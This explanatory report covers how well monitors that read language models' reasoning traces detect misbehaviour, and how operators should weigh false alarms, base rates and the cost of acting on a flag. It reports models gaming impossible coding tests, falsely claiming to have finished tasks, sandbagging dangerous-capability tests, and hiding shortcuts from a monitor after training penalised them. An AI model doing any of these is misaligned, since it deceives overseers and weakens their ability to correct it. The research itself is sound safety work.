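Some of the losses came from the cut-off. On the sarcasm task, AUROCs fell less than the scores based on yes-or-no verdicts, so some detectors could still rank outputs but flagged too many or too few. An operator could choose a new cut-off using labelled outputs from the new task. Ivanova and colleagues produced such labels by running each question 50 times with the user's opinion and 50 times without it.

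## Monitoring for a named misbehaviour instead of faithfulness

Labels for unfaithfulness are hard to get because they depend on why a model gave its answer. Many operators have a narrower concern, such as whether a coding model cheated on its tests. Bowen Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that a monitor can look for such misbehaviour without establishing that the trace is faithful, as did Scott Emmons and colleagues. Guan, Wang and colleagues built a set of tests around this idea in *Monitoring Monitorability*.

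Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions. This depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a faithful trace in French is no use to a monitor that can't read French. A trace can also be incomplete and still easy to monitor. In their example, a model does a long multiplication without writing out that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the trace. They consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement for monitoring, and hard or impossible to measure.

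The evaluation organisation METR took a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR tested whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and concluded that they might.

### Labels that come from the act

Single outputs are easier to label when the label depends on what the model did. Suppose a coding task sets a length limit that no correct program could meet. If the tests pass at the end of the run, the model must have tampered with them or found a way around them. Researchers can label that output without rerunning the prompt or reading the trace, so they can use the label to check whether a monitor that read the trace would have caught it.

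Guan and colleagues used five groups of tests like this.

| Test | Set-up | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | Unachievable limits on a program's length or running time, or an unachievable accuracy target | The tests pass |
| Flaky tools | Chart questions with the chart missing, or tasks in which every tool call fails | The model lies about finishing, or hides that it could not |
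| Repository sabotage | A realistic task in a copy of OpenAI's code, with instructions to do something malicious as well | A serious attempt at the malicious task |
| SHADE-Arena | Malicious side tasks in 14 hand-built environments | Success at the side task |
| Anti-scheming | Five existing datasets, including one on falsifying logs | The original datasets' criteria |

Some of these labels are more objective than others. The run shows whether the tests passed, but a judge decides whether a model lied about finishing a task or seriously attempted sabotage. The sabotage judge has access to the malicious instruction, but the monitor does not and has to look for credible signs of sabotage.

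Guan and colleagues also tried to label the reasoning itself, using questions with only a few known ways to reach the answer. One question is to find the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle) from its lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three ways to solve it, each using particular results from relativity. A model that gives the right speed almost certainly used one of them, so if none appears in the trace, the trace probably leaves out something the model did.

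This comes close to a faithfulness label for a single output, but only for correct answers. A model with a wrong answer may have used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake. The label would also be wrong if the model used a method the experts had missed, or had memorised the answer to a published question.

### What the monitors caught

GPT-5 Thinking was the monitor in most of these experiments. It received only the reasoning, only the actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything. Averaged over all the tests, it did much better with only the reasoning than with only the actions, and generally best with everything.

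That average includes hint tests and the tests with known solution routes, where the final answer alone gives little evidence of how the model reached it. The benefit of seeing the reasoning may be smaller for cheating, which often leaves evidence in the code. This benefit also varied between models. On tests without tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest of the tested models to monitor from its reasoning, but relatively easy to monitor from its actions.

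A monitor can occasionally do worse when it sees more. In OpenAI's training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few outputs whose final response had fooled the monitor with text that seemed designed to fool the model grading the answers.

On the five misbehaviour tests, the monitors caught most of the bad outputs in every group except flaky tools. Their overall scores were lower mainly because of false alarms, some of which were label errors. In SHADE-Arena and the sabotage tests, monitors often flagged models that had tried the malicious task and failed, but the labels counted these failed attempts as good behaviour. Guan and colleagues removed some of these cases.

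They also looked for bad outputs that the monitors had missed. Outside flaky tools, the only ones they found seemed to be mislabelled. This is hard to reconcile with another example in the paper, where a model cheats on an impossible coding task, tells the user it has implemented the fix, and mentions nothing suspicious in its trace. In a more readable trace from the same kind of task, the model considers replacing the clock that times its program and calls this "arguably cheating".

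In the flaky tools setting, the written reasoning behind some bad outputs did not reveal the misbehaviour. A model can falsely claim to have finished a task without planning to, so it has little reason to write about the lie. A monitor that saw the model's actions would see both the failed tool calls and the claim of success, so the actions may be a better place to look for this kind of lie.

Operators can make outputs easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally did better with longer reasoning traces, and that a smaller model reasoning for longer can sometimes match a larger one while being easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. They also asked models follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the replies, which substantially improved monitoring in many tests. This could help with a single suspicious output because it provides new evidence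 about that output, although the new reasoning could be unfaithful too.

Better-behaved models produce fewer bad outputs on which to test a monitor. Guan and colleagues do not report results for such tests with fewer than three positive cases. With exactly three, the monitor's measured detection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

### Impossible tasks that were possible

The outside researchers who re-ran OpenAI's hint tests in August 2026 also rebuilt its impossible coding tasks. OpenAI had set each limit by dividing a known solution's length or running time by some factor, which makes a task impossible only if the known solution is close to the best possible. In one task, the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid program in 93.

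With stricter limits, it was sometimes unclear whether the model had cheated. In a version that told the model not to cheat, one limit was 20 characters. The model treated this limit as a mistake, raised it to 2,000 in the test file and wrote an ordinary solution. The researchers leaned towards calling this cheating, but found some of the model's arguments in such cases fairly convincing.

They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash five times on each task.

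| Limit | Runs | Runs that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 250 | 24 (9.6%) |
| Length, told not to cheat | 250 | 10 (4.0%) |
| Running time | 125 | 24 (19.2%) |
| Running time, told not to cheat | 125 | 14 (11.2%) |

One of the researchers then read all 72 passing runs. All 14 in the last row were genuine solutions, so labelling them "cheated" was wrong. On both length tests, the monitor's score rose by about 17 percentage points when only hacks without a good excuse counted as cheating, rather than every passing run. On the first running-time test, the score was zero under every definition because the monitor, also DeepSeek-V4-Flash, flagged none of the passing runs.

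The 17-point change comes from very few outputs. With ten passing runs, each one changes the measured share caught by 10 points. These rates might also be quite different for another model.

This kind of label error makes a monitor look worse than it is. A monitor that does not flag the 93-character program is right, but the test counts this as a miss. If a quarter of the passing runs were genuine solutions, a monitor that caught every real cheat and raised no false alarms would appear to catch only 75% of cheats.

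But the researchers could find these errors by reading the code and checking whether it solved the problem. A similar check could not have settled whether a hint caused a particular answer. The best argument for monitoring named misbehaviour seems to be that people can check many of the labels one output at a time, even though the labels are imperfect.

### When the reason is the misbehaviour

In the 20-character example, it is easy to see that the model changed the test file. It is much harder to tell whether it did so to correct an apparent mistake in the limit or just to make the tests pass. That depends on what produced the change, so it is still a question about faithfulness.

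Critics of the monitorability position object that a reader can predict an action from a trace without learning the most important reason for it. Suppose a model writes that it will delete a log file to free disk space, but is removing evidence of an earlier mistake. A monitor for deleted logs would correctly flag the output, but an operator who believed the stated reason would buy more storage and keep using the model.

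Some misbehaviour is defined by why the model does it. Bürger and colleagues give the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The wrong answers are harmless in themselves, and the concern is why the model gave them.

In OpenAI's sandbagging test, the model learns that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of a dangerous subject. One trace includes "So choose C to be wrong. Do it," which is about as clear as evidence from a single output gets. In another, the model just reaches a wrong answer, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether it underperformed deliberately or made an honest mistake. A monitor can therefore identify some cases of sandbagging with confidence, but it can't rule out sandbagging just because a trace looks innocent.

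### Whether needed reasoning is readable

Emmons and colleagues partly answer this. A language model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work while producing one token. For anything longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so some of the information it uses must be in the trace. They argue that earlier monitoring failures came from tasks where the model didn't need the trace and could write a justification for an answer it had already reached. They expect monitoring to work when the model needs the trace.

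The argument guarantees that the trace contains some of the information, but not that a reader can recognise it. Bürger and colleagues also think that dividing traces into needed and not needed is too coarse. They distinguish four levels, which they illustrate with a model that cheats on a coding task:

- **Level 0:** The task and the cheat are both simple, so the model may not need the trace at all.
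- **Level 1:** The model needs the trace to understand a hard task, but once it realises it can't solve the task, it can decide to hard-code the expected results without further reasoning.
- **Level 2:** The possibility of cheating influences the reasoning the model needs, but no part of that reasoning is specifically about cheating.
- **Level 3:** The cheat is so complicated that the model must spend many consecutive steps planning it.

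Their thyroid experiment tested Level 1. The patient's sex influenced many diagnoses, but the traces almost never used it as a reason. The experiment included only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without a trace. A field in the patient records called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24% of correct diagnoses, and it too almost never appeared as a reason.

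On a second medical task with 48 possible diseases, age and sex also appeared as reasons in the traces much less often than they affected the diagnosis. Two other apparent failures, involving a family history of anaemia and the host city of an Olympic Games, could be due to chance.

Inserting the thyroxine field only after the model had settled on an answer produced about 14% of the field's total effect, so most of its influence seems to have worked through the reasoning, as with sex. Both failures are therefore at Level 2 or above.

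The results refute the simple claim that a trace is readable whenever the model needs it, but not the narrower claim about complicated plans. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable at Level 3 if the required planning is long enough. They think Emmons and colleagues' experiments, in which monitoring was nearly perfect, were very likely at that level. Their own experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters.

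A diagnosis influenced by the patient's sex is also quite different from a cheated test, because the diagnosis may be correct and nothing in the final output looks wrong. The result is more relevant to cases like hiring discrimination, where the misbehaviour is letting an attribute influence a decision.

The forum post *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* supports Emmons and colleagues' findings, but adds that whether a model needs its trace depends on the model as well as the task, so an operator would have to test the model they use. The post also found that models often write out their reasoning when they don't need to. This appears to be a habit from training, and further training could remove it.

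An operator looking at one output will rarely know which level applies. Many ordinary cheats, such as hard-coding an expected result, need little planning, so their absence from the trace is weak evidence that the model did not cheat.

### Reports from training and use

OpenAI already uses monitors that read reasoning traces, both during training and on the agents its staff use internally. Guan and colleagues say that false positives from deception monitors have not been a big bottleneck on internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but they call this anecdotal and give no figures. It suggests that staff can cope with the flags. It doesn't show how many deceptive outputs the monitors missed, or how likely a particular flag is to be right, which also depends on how rare deception is.

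Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, while words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

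In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

OpenAI deliberately trained a model the size of o4-mini with a penalty for reasoning traces that discussed any of three topics, including cheating on tests. Monitorability fell slightly on the impossible coding tasks and hardly at all elsewhere. Guan and colleagues suspect the effect was small because these topics rarely came up in training. The damage from such a penalty may therefore depend on how often it applies.

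Google's figures also show why counting suspicious words is a poor way to track cheating. Someone who watched only the 61% drop in those words would have thought the model was improving. If shortcuts became 26% more common and the share mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, the number of mentioned shortcuts fell by only about 10%. Most of the drop in words must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from fewer mentions per trace or fewer traces that considered a shortcut and rejected it.

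For a single output, the main effect is that a clean trace becomes less reassuring. Suppose 10% of outputs took a shortcut at the start of the run and 12.6% at the end, and a monitor flagged exactly the outputs that mentioned the shortcut. The chance that an unflagged output contained a shortcut would rise from 1.2% to 5.0%.

Google could count the silent shortcuts because it had a way to check the solutions for them. An operator with a similar check could apply it to each output, whatever the trace contained. On tasks without such a check, nobody would know how many silent shortcuts the monitor missed.

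## False alarms, missed cases and the cost of acting on a flag

How likely a flag is to be right depends on three numbers: the base rate π, the true positive rate *t* and the false positive rate *f*. Out of all outputs, a share π*t* are unfaithful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)*f* are faithful and flagged, so

precision = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

Suppose a detector flags 80% of unfaithful outputs and 5% of faithful ones, and checks 10,000 outputs.

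| Base rate | Unfaithful outputs flagged | Faithful outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2,640 of 3,300 | 335 of 6,700 | 89% |
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | about 500 of 9,990 | 1.6% |

The 33% row matches the base rate in FaithCoT-Bench. If only 1% of outputs in ordinary use were unfaithful, six out of seven flags from the same detector would be wrong.

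Nobody knows the base rate of unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use. If it covered the same range across models as the rates Arcuschin and colleagues reported for pairs of questions, from 0.04% to 13.5%, this detector's precision would range from 0.6% to 71%.

An operator can't estimate the base rate well from the number of flags. The detector flags 5.75% of outputs when 1% are unfaithful and 5.08% when 0.1% are. To tell these cases apart, the operator would need to know the false positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

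### An old problem in testing and computer security

Meehl and Rosen (1955) addressed this problem for psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. At a base rate of 1%, someone who never flagged anything would be correct on 9,900 of the 10,000 outputs. The detector is correct on 80 + 9,405 = 9,485, so it fails this standard. It passes only when its correct flags outnumber its false ones, which here requires a base rate above 1 in 17, or about 6%.

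Meehl and Rosen complained that publications on such tests "virtually never" reported base rates. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they also noticed colleagues confusing the share of patients who show a sign with the share of people showing the sign who are patients. Someone who hears that a detector catches 80% of unfaithful outputs and concludes that 80% of its flags are right makes the same mistake.

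*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the argument to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day. An intrusion affects about ten records, so the log amounts to 100,000 events a day, of which perhaps two are intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

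Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such a system. With one false alarm per 100,000 events, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. The same applies when unfaithful outputs are rare. At a base rate of 1%, raising the example detector's true positive rate from 80% to 100% increases precision only from 14% to 17%. Cutting its false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% instead increases precision to 62%.

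He also thought that frequent false alarms would lead operators to ignore the real ones. No experiments had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system long before half its alarms were false.

### A score of 0.98 with a precision of 9%

Guan and colleagues score monitors by multiplying the true positive rate by the true negative rate, the share of good outputs left unflagged. (For hint tests they use the modified version based on the minimum attributable share.) A monitor with both rates at 99% scores 0.98. Suppose it checks 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. It flags 99 of the bad outputs and 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so its precision is 99/1,098, or 9%.

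Guan and colleagues chose this score because it does not depend on the base rate. They wanted to compare models that misbehave at different rates, and F1 and accuracy would change with those rates even if the monitor worked equally well on every model's outputs. Unlike F1, the score is also zero for a monitor that flags everything. It suits researchers comparing models, but an operator still has to work out the precision separately.

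The product of the true positive rate and the true negative rate also doesn't show which kind of error a monitor makes. A monitor with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 20% gets the same score. At a base rate of 1%, precision is 14% for the first monitor and 4.6% for the second.

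Researchers who study the control of untrusted models often avoid this by setting the cut-off so that the monitor flags a small, fixed share of neutral data, such as ordinary production traffic. They then report how many bad outputs the monitor catches at that cut-off. Guan and colleagues did not do this, and they expect their monitors to raise fewer false alarms on production traffic than in their tests. Setting the cut-off on ordinary traffic works well for misbehaviour that is known to be rare, because nearly every flag on that traffic is then a false alarm. It is harder to do for unfaithfulness, which may not be rare.

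### Measured error rates

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of outputs, each containing one response with misbehaviour and one without. The misbehaviour fell into three categories: safety violations such as insecure code, answers swayed by a cue in the prompt, and gaming of the task or its grading. Monitors that missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates.

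Yang and colleagues also varied the monitor's instructions. In one version it gave only a verdict, and in another it had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported.

| Monitor | Missed, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
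| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Requiring monitors to quote evidence made three of the four flag more often, perhaps because a monitor that looks for something to quote usually finds it. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mainly trades missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse. Qwen3-14B was an exception, with fewer of both.

About 70% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdict-only flags are right on the benchmark, where half the outputs are bad. If only 1% of outputs were bad, the same error rates would mean that 2.3% of flags were right. The real figure might be higher, because many of the benchmark's harmless responses answered prompts designed to elicit misbehavior and probably look more suspicious than ordinary responses.

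The outputs swayed by a cue are the closest to those from a hint test. Yang and colleagues kept cases where a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested. With verdicts only, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 24% of these cases and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless responses. Qwen3-14B missed 49% and wrongly flagged 14%.

These figures don't measure how well monitors detect unfaithful reasoning, because an output counted as misbehaviour whether or not its trace mentioned the cue's influence. A monitor could also do well just by solving the problem, since all the swayed answers were wrong and all the harmless ones were right. Yang and colleagues tried up to five times to get a suitable pair for each question, so some of the switches may have happened by chance.

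Training a monitor on examples can increase the share of cases it misses. Yang and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, which missed 49% of the gaming in coding tasks before any training. After training on insecure code, it missed almost no insecure code and raised false alarms on only 3% of safe code, but it missed 86% of the gaming. A version trained on all 153,581 of their examples missed 70%.

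*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower false alarm rate. Its monitor prompts Gemini 3 Flash to check each step of a trace for nine types of reasoning error. The monitor raised a false alarm on 1.04% of 193 traces without errors, compared with 3.63% for an existing model trained to score steps in mathematics and 84.46% for a prompt designed to find factual errors.

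The 1.04% is two traces, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 3.7%. The 3.63% is seven traces, so the difference could be due to chance. If a detector of unfaithful traces had the same 1.04% false alarm rate and caught 80% of its targets, its precision at a base rate of 1% would be 44%, but across the confidence interval it could be anywhere from 18% to more than 85%. The monitor looks for mistakes, so its false alarm rate for unfaithfulness could be quite different.

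Testing a detector takes many more outputs when unfaithful ones are rare. If one output in a thousand is unfaithful, a detector that catches 80% of them needs a false positive rate below 0.08% for most of its flags to be right. If a test finds no false alarms in *n* faithful outputs, the upper end of the 95% range for the false positive rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.08% would therefore take about 3,700 faithful outputs with no false alarms, nearly four times as many as the released FaithCoT-Bench data contain.

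### When to act

A flag with a low precision can still be worth acting on if a missed output would do much more harm than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that an output is unfaithful, given everything the operator knows about it. Acting on a faithful output costs *C*ᶠ, and ignoring an unfaithful one costs *C*ᵐ. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C*ᶠ and the expected cost of ignoring is *pC*ᵐ, so the operator should act when

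*p* > *C*ᶠ / (*C*ᶠ + *C*ᵐ).

Both costs are measured relative to the right decision. Suppose that using an unfaithful output causes £100 of harm on average, and that a reviewer who charges £5 per output always recognises the problem. An unnecessary review costs £5. Missing an unfaithful output costs £95 more than reviewing it would have, so review is worthwhile when *p* is above 5/(5 + 95), or 5%. If blocking a faithful output costs £40, for instance because a customer gets no answer, blocking is worthwhile when *p* is above 40/(40 + 100), or about 29%.

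With the example detector and a base rate of 1%, a flagged output has a 14% chance of being unfaithful, so the operator should review it but not block it automatically. At a base rate of 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%, and even a review isn't worth the effort. At a base rate of 33%, blocking a flagged output leads to a slightly lower average loss than reviewing it, and an unflagged output still has a 9% chance of being unfaithful, so it is also worth reviewing.

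When a false alarm and a missed case cost the same, the threshold is 50%. This gives Meehl and Rosen's standard, that a test should produce more correct decisions than the base rate alone. In practice, the costs vary widely between outputs. An unfaithful trace behind a film recommendation may do no harm, while one behind a drug dose might do £10,000 of harm. A £5 review of the drug dose is therefore worthwhile whenever *p*, the probability that the trace is unfaithful, is above 0.05%. At a base rate of 1%, *p* is above this threshold even for an unflagged output.

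Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer recognises only half of the unfaithful outputs, a £5 review saves £50 on average when the output is unfaithful. The review then saves more than it costs only if the probability of unfaithfulness is above 10%, rather than 5%.

The rule needs a real probability, but a judge's score of 80 out of 100 for unfaithfulness doesn't necessarily mean there is an 80% chance that the trace is unfaithful. A cut-off that works on one kind of question may also flag nearly everything on another, as Ivanova and colleagues' monitors did.

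A model's stated confidence does not reliably show which of its reasoning steps are wrong. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and state their confidence after every step. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistake in each solution. At that step, the models' average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence distinguished wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56.

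### When false alarms damage good reasoning

Theron also measured what happens if a system responds to a flag by casting doubt on the model's reasoning. He cut solutions off after a step, inserted a note giving either 10% or 95% confidence in the work so far, and let the model continue. The 10% note led to more correct final answers than the 95% note when the step was wrong, but fewer when it was right, because models often abandoned sound reasoning.

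The same cost rule gives the lowest precision at which the response does more good than harm. A false alarm loses accuracy by adding the note after a right step, and a miss forgoes the accuracy that the note would have gained after a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the loss was 13.0 percentage points and the gain 10.2, so the break-even precision is 13.0/(13.0 + 10.2), or 56%.

| Model | Gain after wrong steps | Loss after right steps | Break-even precision | Break-even if told to recheck |
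|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3 points | 3.5 points | 35.8% | 27.7% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 points | 18.1 points | 44.6% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 points | 13.0 points | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7 points | 7.6 points | 67.3% | 81.4% |

The last column comes from prompts that also told the model to re-examine its work whenever its confidence fell below 50%. A detector with 14% precision would make all four models less accurate with either prompt.

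The lowest figure, 20.5% for Phi-4, is uncertain because it is based on only 18 correct partial solutions, and the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. The comparison with a 95% note also makes responding to a flag look better than it would in practice, where the alternative is to leave the solution alone. Mistral recovered from 6.6% of wrong steps when it kept its own stated confidence, compared with 4.7% after the 95% note and 8.4% after the 10% note. The 10% note therefore gains only 1.8 points over Mistral's own confidence. If the loss after right steps stayed the same, the break-even precision would rise from 67% to about 81%.

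These were mistakes in mathematics rather than unfaithful traces, and larger models may respond differently to doubt. Still, the experiment shows that a false alarm can do harm beyond wasting time, and that the same detector can help one model and harm another.

### Choosing a response

Exam boards investigate person-fit flags before acting on them, and operators can do the same with flagged outputs. Responses to a flag differ in the consequences of a false alarm and in what the operator can learn from them.

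| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Log the output | Storage | Allow a later audit, but not prevent immediate harm |
| Rerun the prompt | Computing time | Estimate how a cue affects the model's answers |
| Run another detector | Computing time and a delay | Add evidence about this output, if the detectors make different mistakes |
| Ask a person | The reviewer's time and a longer delay | Catch visible flaws and weigh the consequences |
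| Block the output | The loss of a good answer | Prevent harm immediately |

Blocking an output because its reasoning is unfaithful is a crude response, since the answer may well be right. Nearly half of the unfaithful traces in Shen and colleagues' original labels had correct answers. An operator who cares mainly about the answer could check it by another method and deliver it without the trace.

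A check that uses few resources can select which outputs go to one that uses more. Suppose the example detector checks all 10,000 outputs at a base rate of 1%, and a judge then checks the 575 it flags. Like the detector, the judge catches 80% of unfaithful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. If their errors are independent, the judge confirms 64 of the 80 correct flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones.

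| Rule | Unfaithful outputs flagged | Faithful outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 14% |
| Both must flag, independent mistakes | 64 of 100 | 25 of 9,900 | 72% |
| Both must flag, judge repeats half the false alarms | 64 of 100 | 248 of 9,900 | 21% |
| Either may flag, independent mistakes | 96 of 100 | 965 of 9,900 | 9% |

Requiring both the detector and the judge to flag an output raises precision from 14% to 72%, but it also increases missed outputs from 20 to 36. The improvement depends heavily on their errors being independent. If the judge repeats half of the detector's false alarms instead of 5%, precision reaches only 21%.

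Two checks are likely to make the same errors when they read the same text, use similar prompts or rely on the same model. If both mostly respond to wrong answers, they would also flag many of the same honest mistakes. An operator needs to run both checks on the same labelled outputs to measure the overlap, because it can't be calculated from their separate error rates. A probe and a judge might overlap less, as they did on Llama's wrong answers.

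Screening also saves reviewers' time. At five minutes each, reviewing all 10,000 outputs would take 833 hours, while reviewing only the 575 that the detector flags would take 48. If both checks must agree and their mistakes are independent, 89 outputs remain, and reviewing them would take about seven and a half hours.

### How many reruns it takes

Rerunning a suspicious prompt with and without a cue can show whether the cue affects the model's answers. The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the rates of the suggested answer without and with the cue, and *p̄* their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each version of the prompt needs about

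*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

runs.

| Rate without the cue | Rate with the cue | Runs per version | Minimum share of suggested answers that depend on the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85% | 10 | 71% |
| 40% | 60% | 97 | 33% |
| 30% | 40% | 356 | 25% |
| 5% | 10% | 435 | 50% |

The formula somewhat underestimates how many runs are needed when the number is small. With 10 runs per version, Fisher's exact test, which does not rely on a normal approximation, would detect the shift from 25% to 85% only about 64% of the time. A few more runs would make up the difference.

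An operator should choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the difference looks significant produces too many false positives. Testing many cues also produces false positives. If none of ten suspected cues has any effect, the chance that at least one test comes out significant at the 5% level could be as high as 40%. Using a 0.5% level for each cue corrects this, but detecting the shift from 30% to 40% then takes 605 runs per version instead of 356.

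Repeated runs, however many, measure how the cue affects answers to this prompt in general and do not show what happened in the flagged output. After 712 runs, an operator might be fairly sure that a cue raises the rate of an answer from 30% to 40%. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, the chance that the flagged answer depended on the cue could still be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

Reruns are therefore most useful for setting a better prior. A cue with no detectable effect after hundreds of runs probably did not change the answer, so a reviewer can look for another explanation. If a cue raises an answer's rate from 1% to 50%, it almost certainly changed the answer, and the operator only has to check whether the trace mentions the cue's influence.

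### Finding the missed cases

An operator learns of a false alarm when a reviewer checks the flagged output, but unfaithful outputs that the detector misses go unnoticed. In the example with a base rate of 1%, the detector leaves 9,425 outputs unflagged, of which 20 are unfaithful. An unflagged output therefore has a 0.2% chance of being unfaithful, which is limited reassurance because the chance was only 1% before the check.

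To estimate how many unfaithful outputs the detector misses, someone has to review a random sample of the unflagged ones. On average, it takes 471 reviews to find one of the 20 missed outputs. If a reviewer checked 500 and found none, the true rate of unfaithful outputs among those unflagged could be as high as 0.6%. That would mean up to 57 missed outputs, and the detector might be catching only 58% of unfaithful outputs instead of 80%.

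A more efficient audit would sample more heavily from outputs that scored just below the cut-off, where missed cases are probably most common, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It should still include some outputs with very low scores, because any unfaithful traces that the detector misses completely will be among them. If the reviewer also misses one, the audit will count it as faithful.
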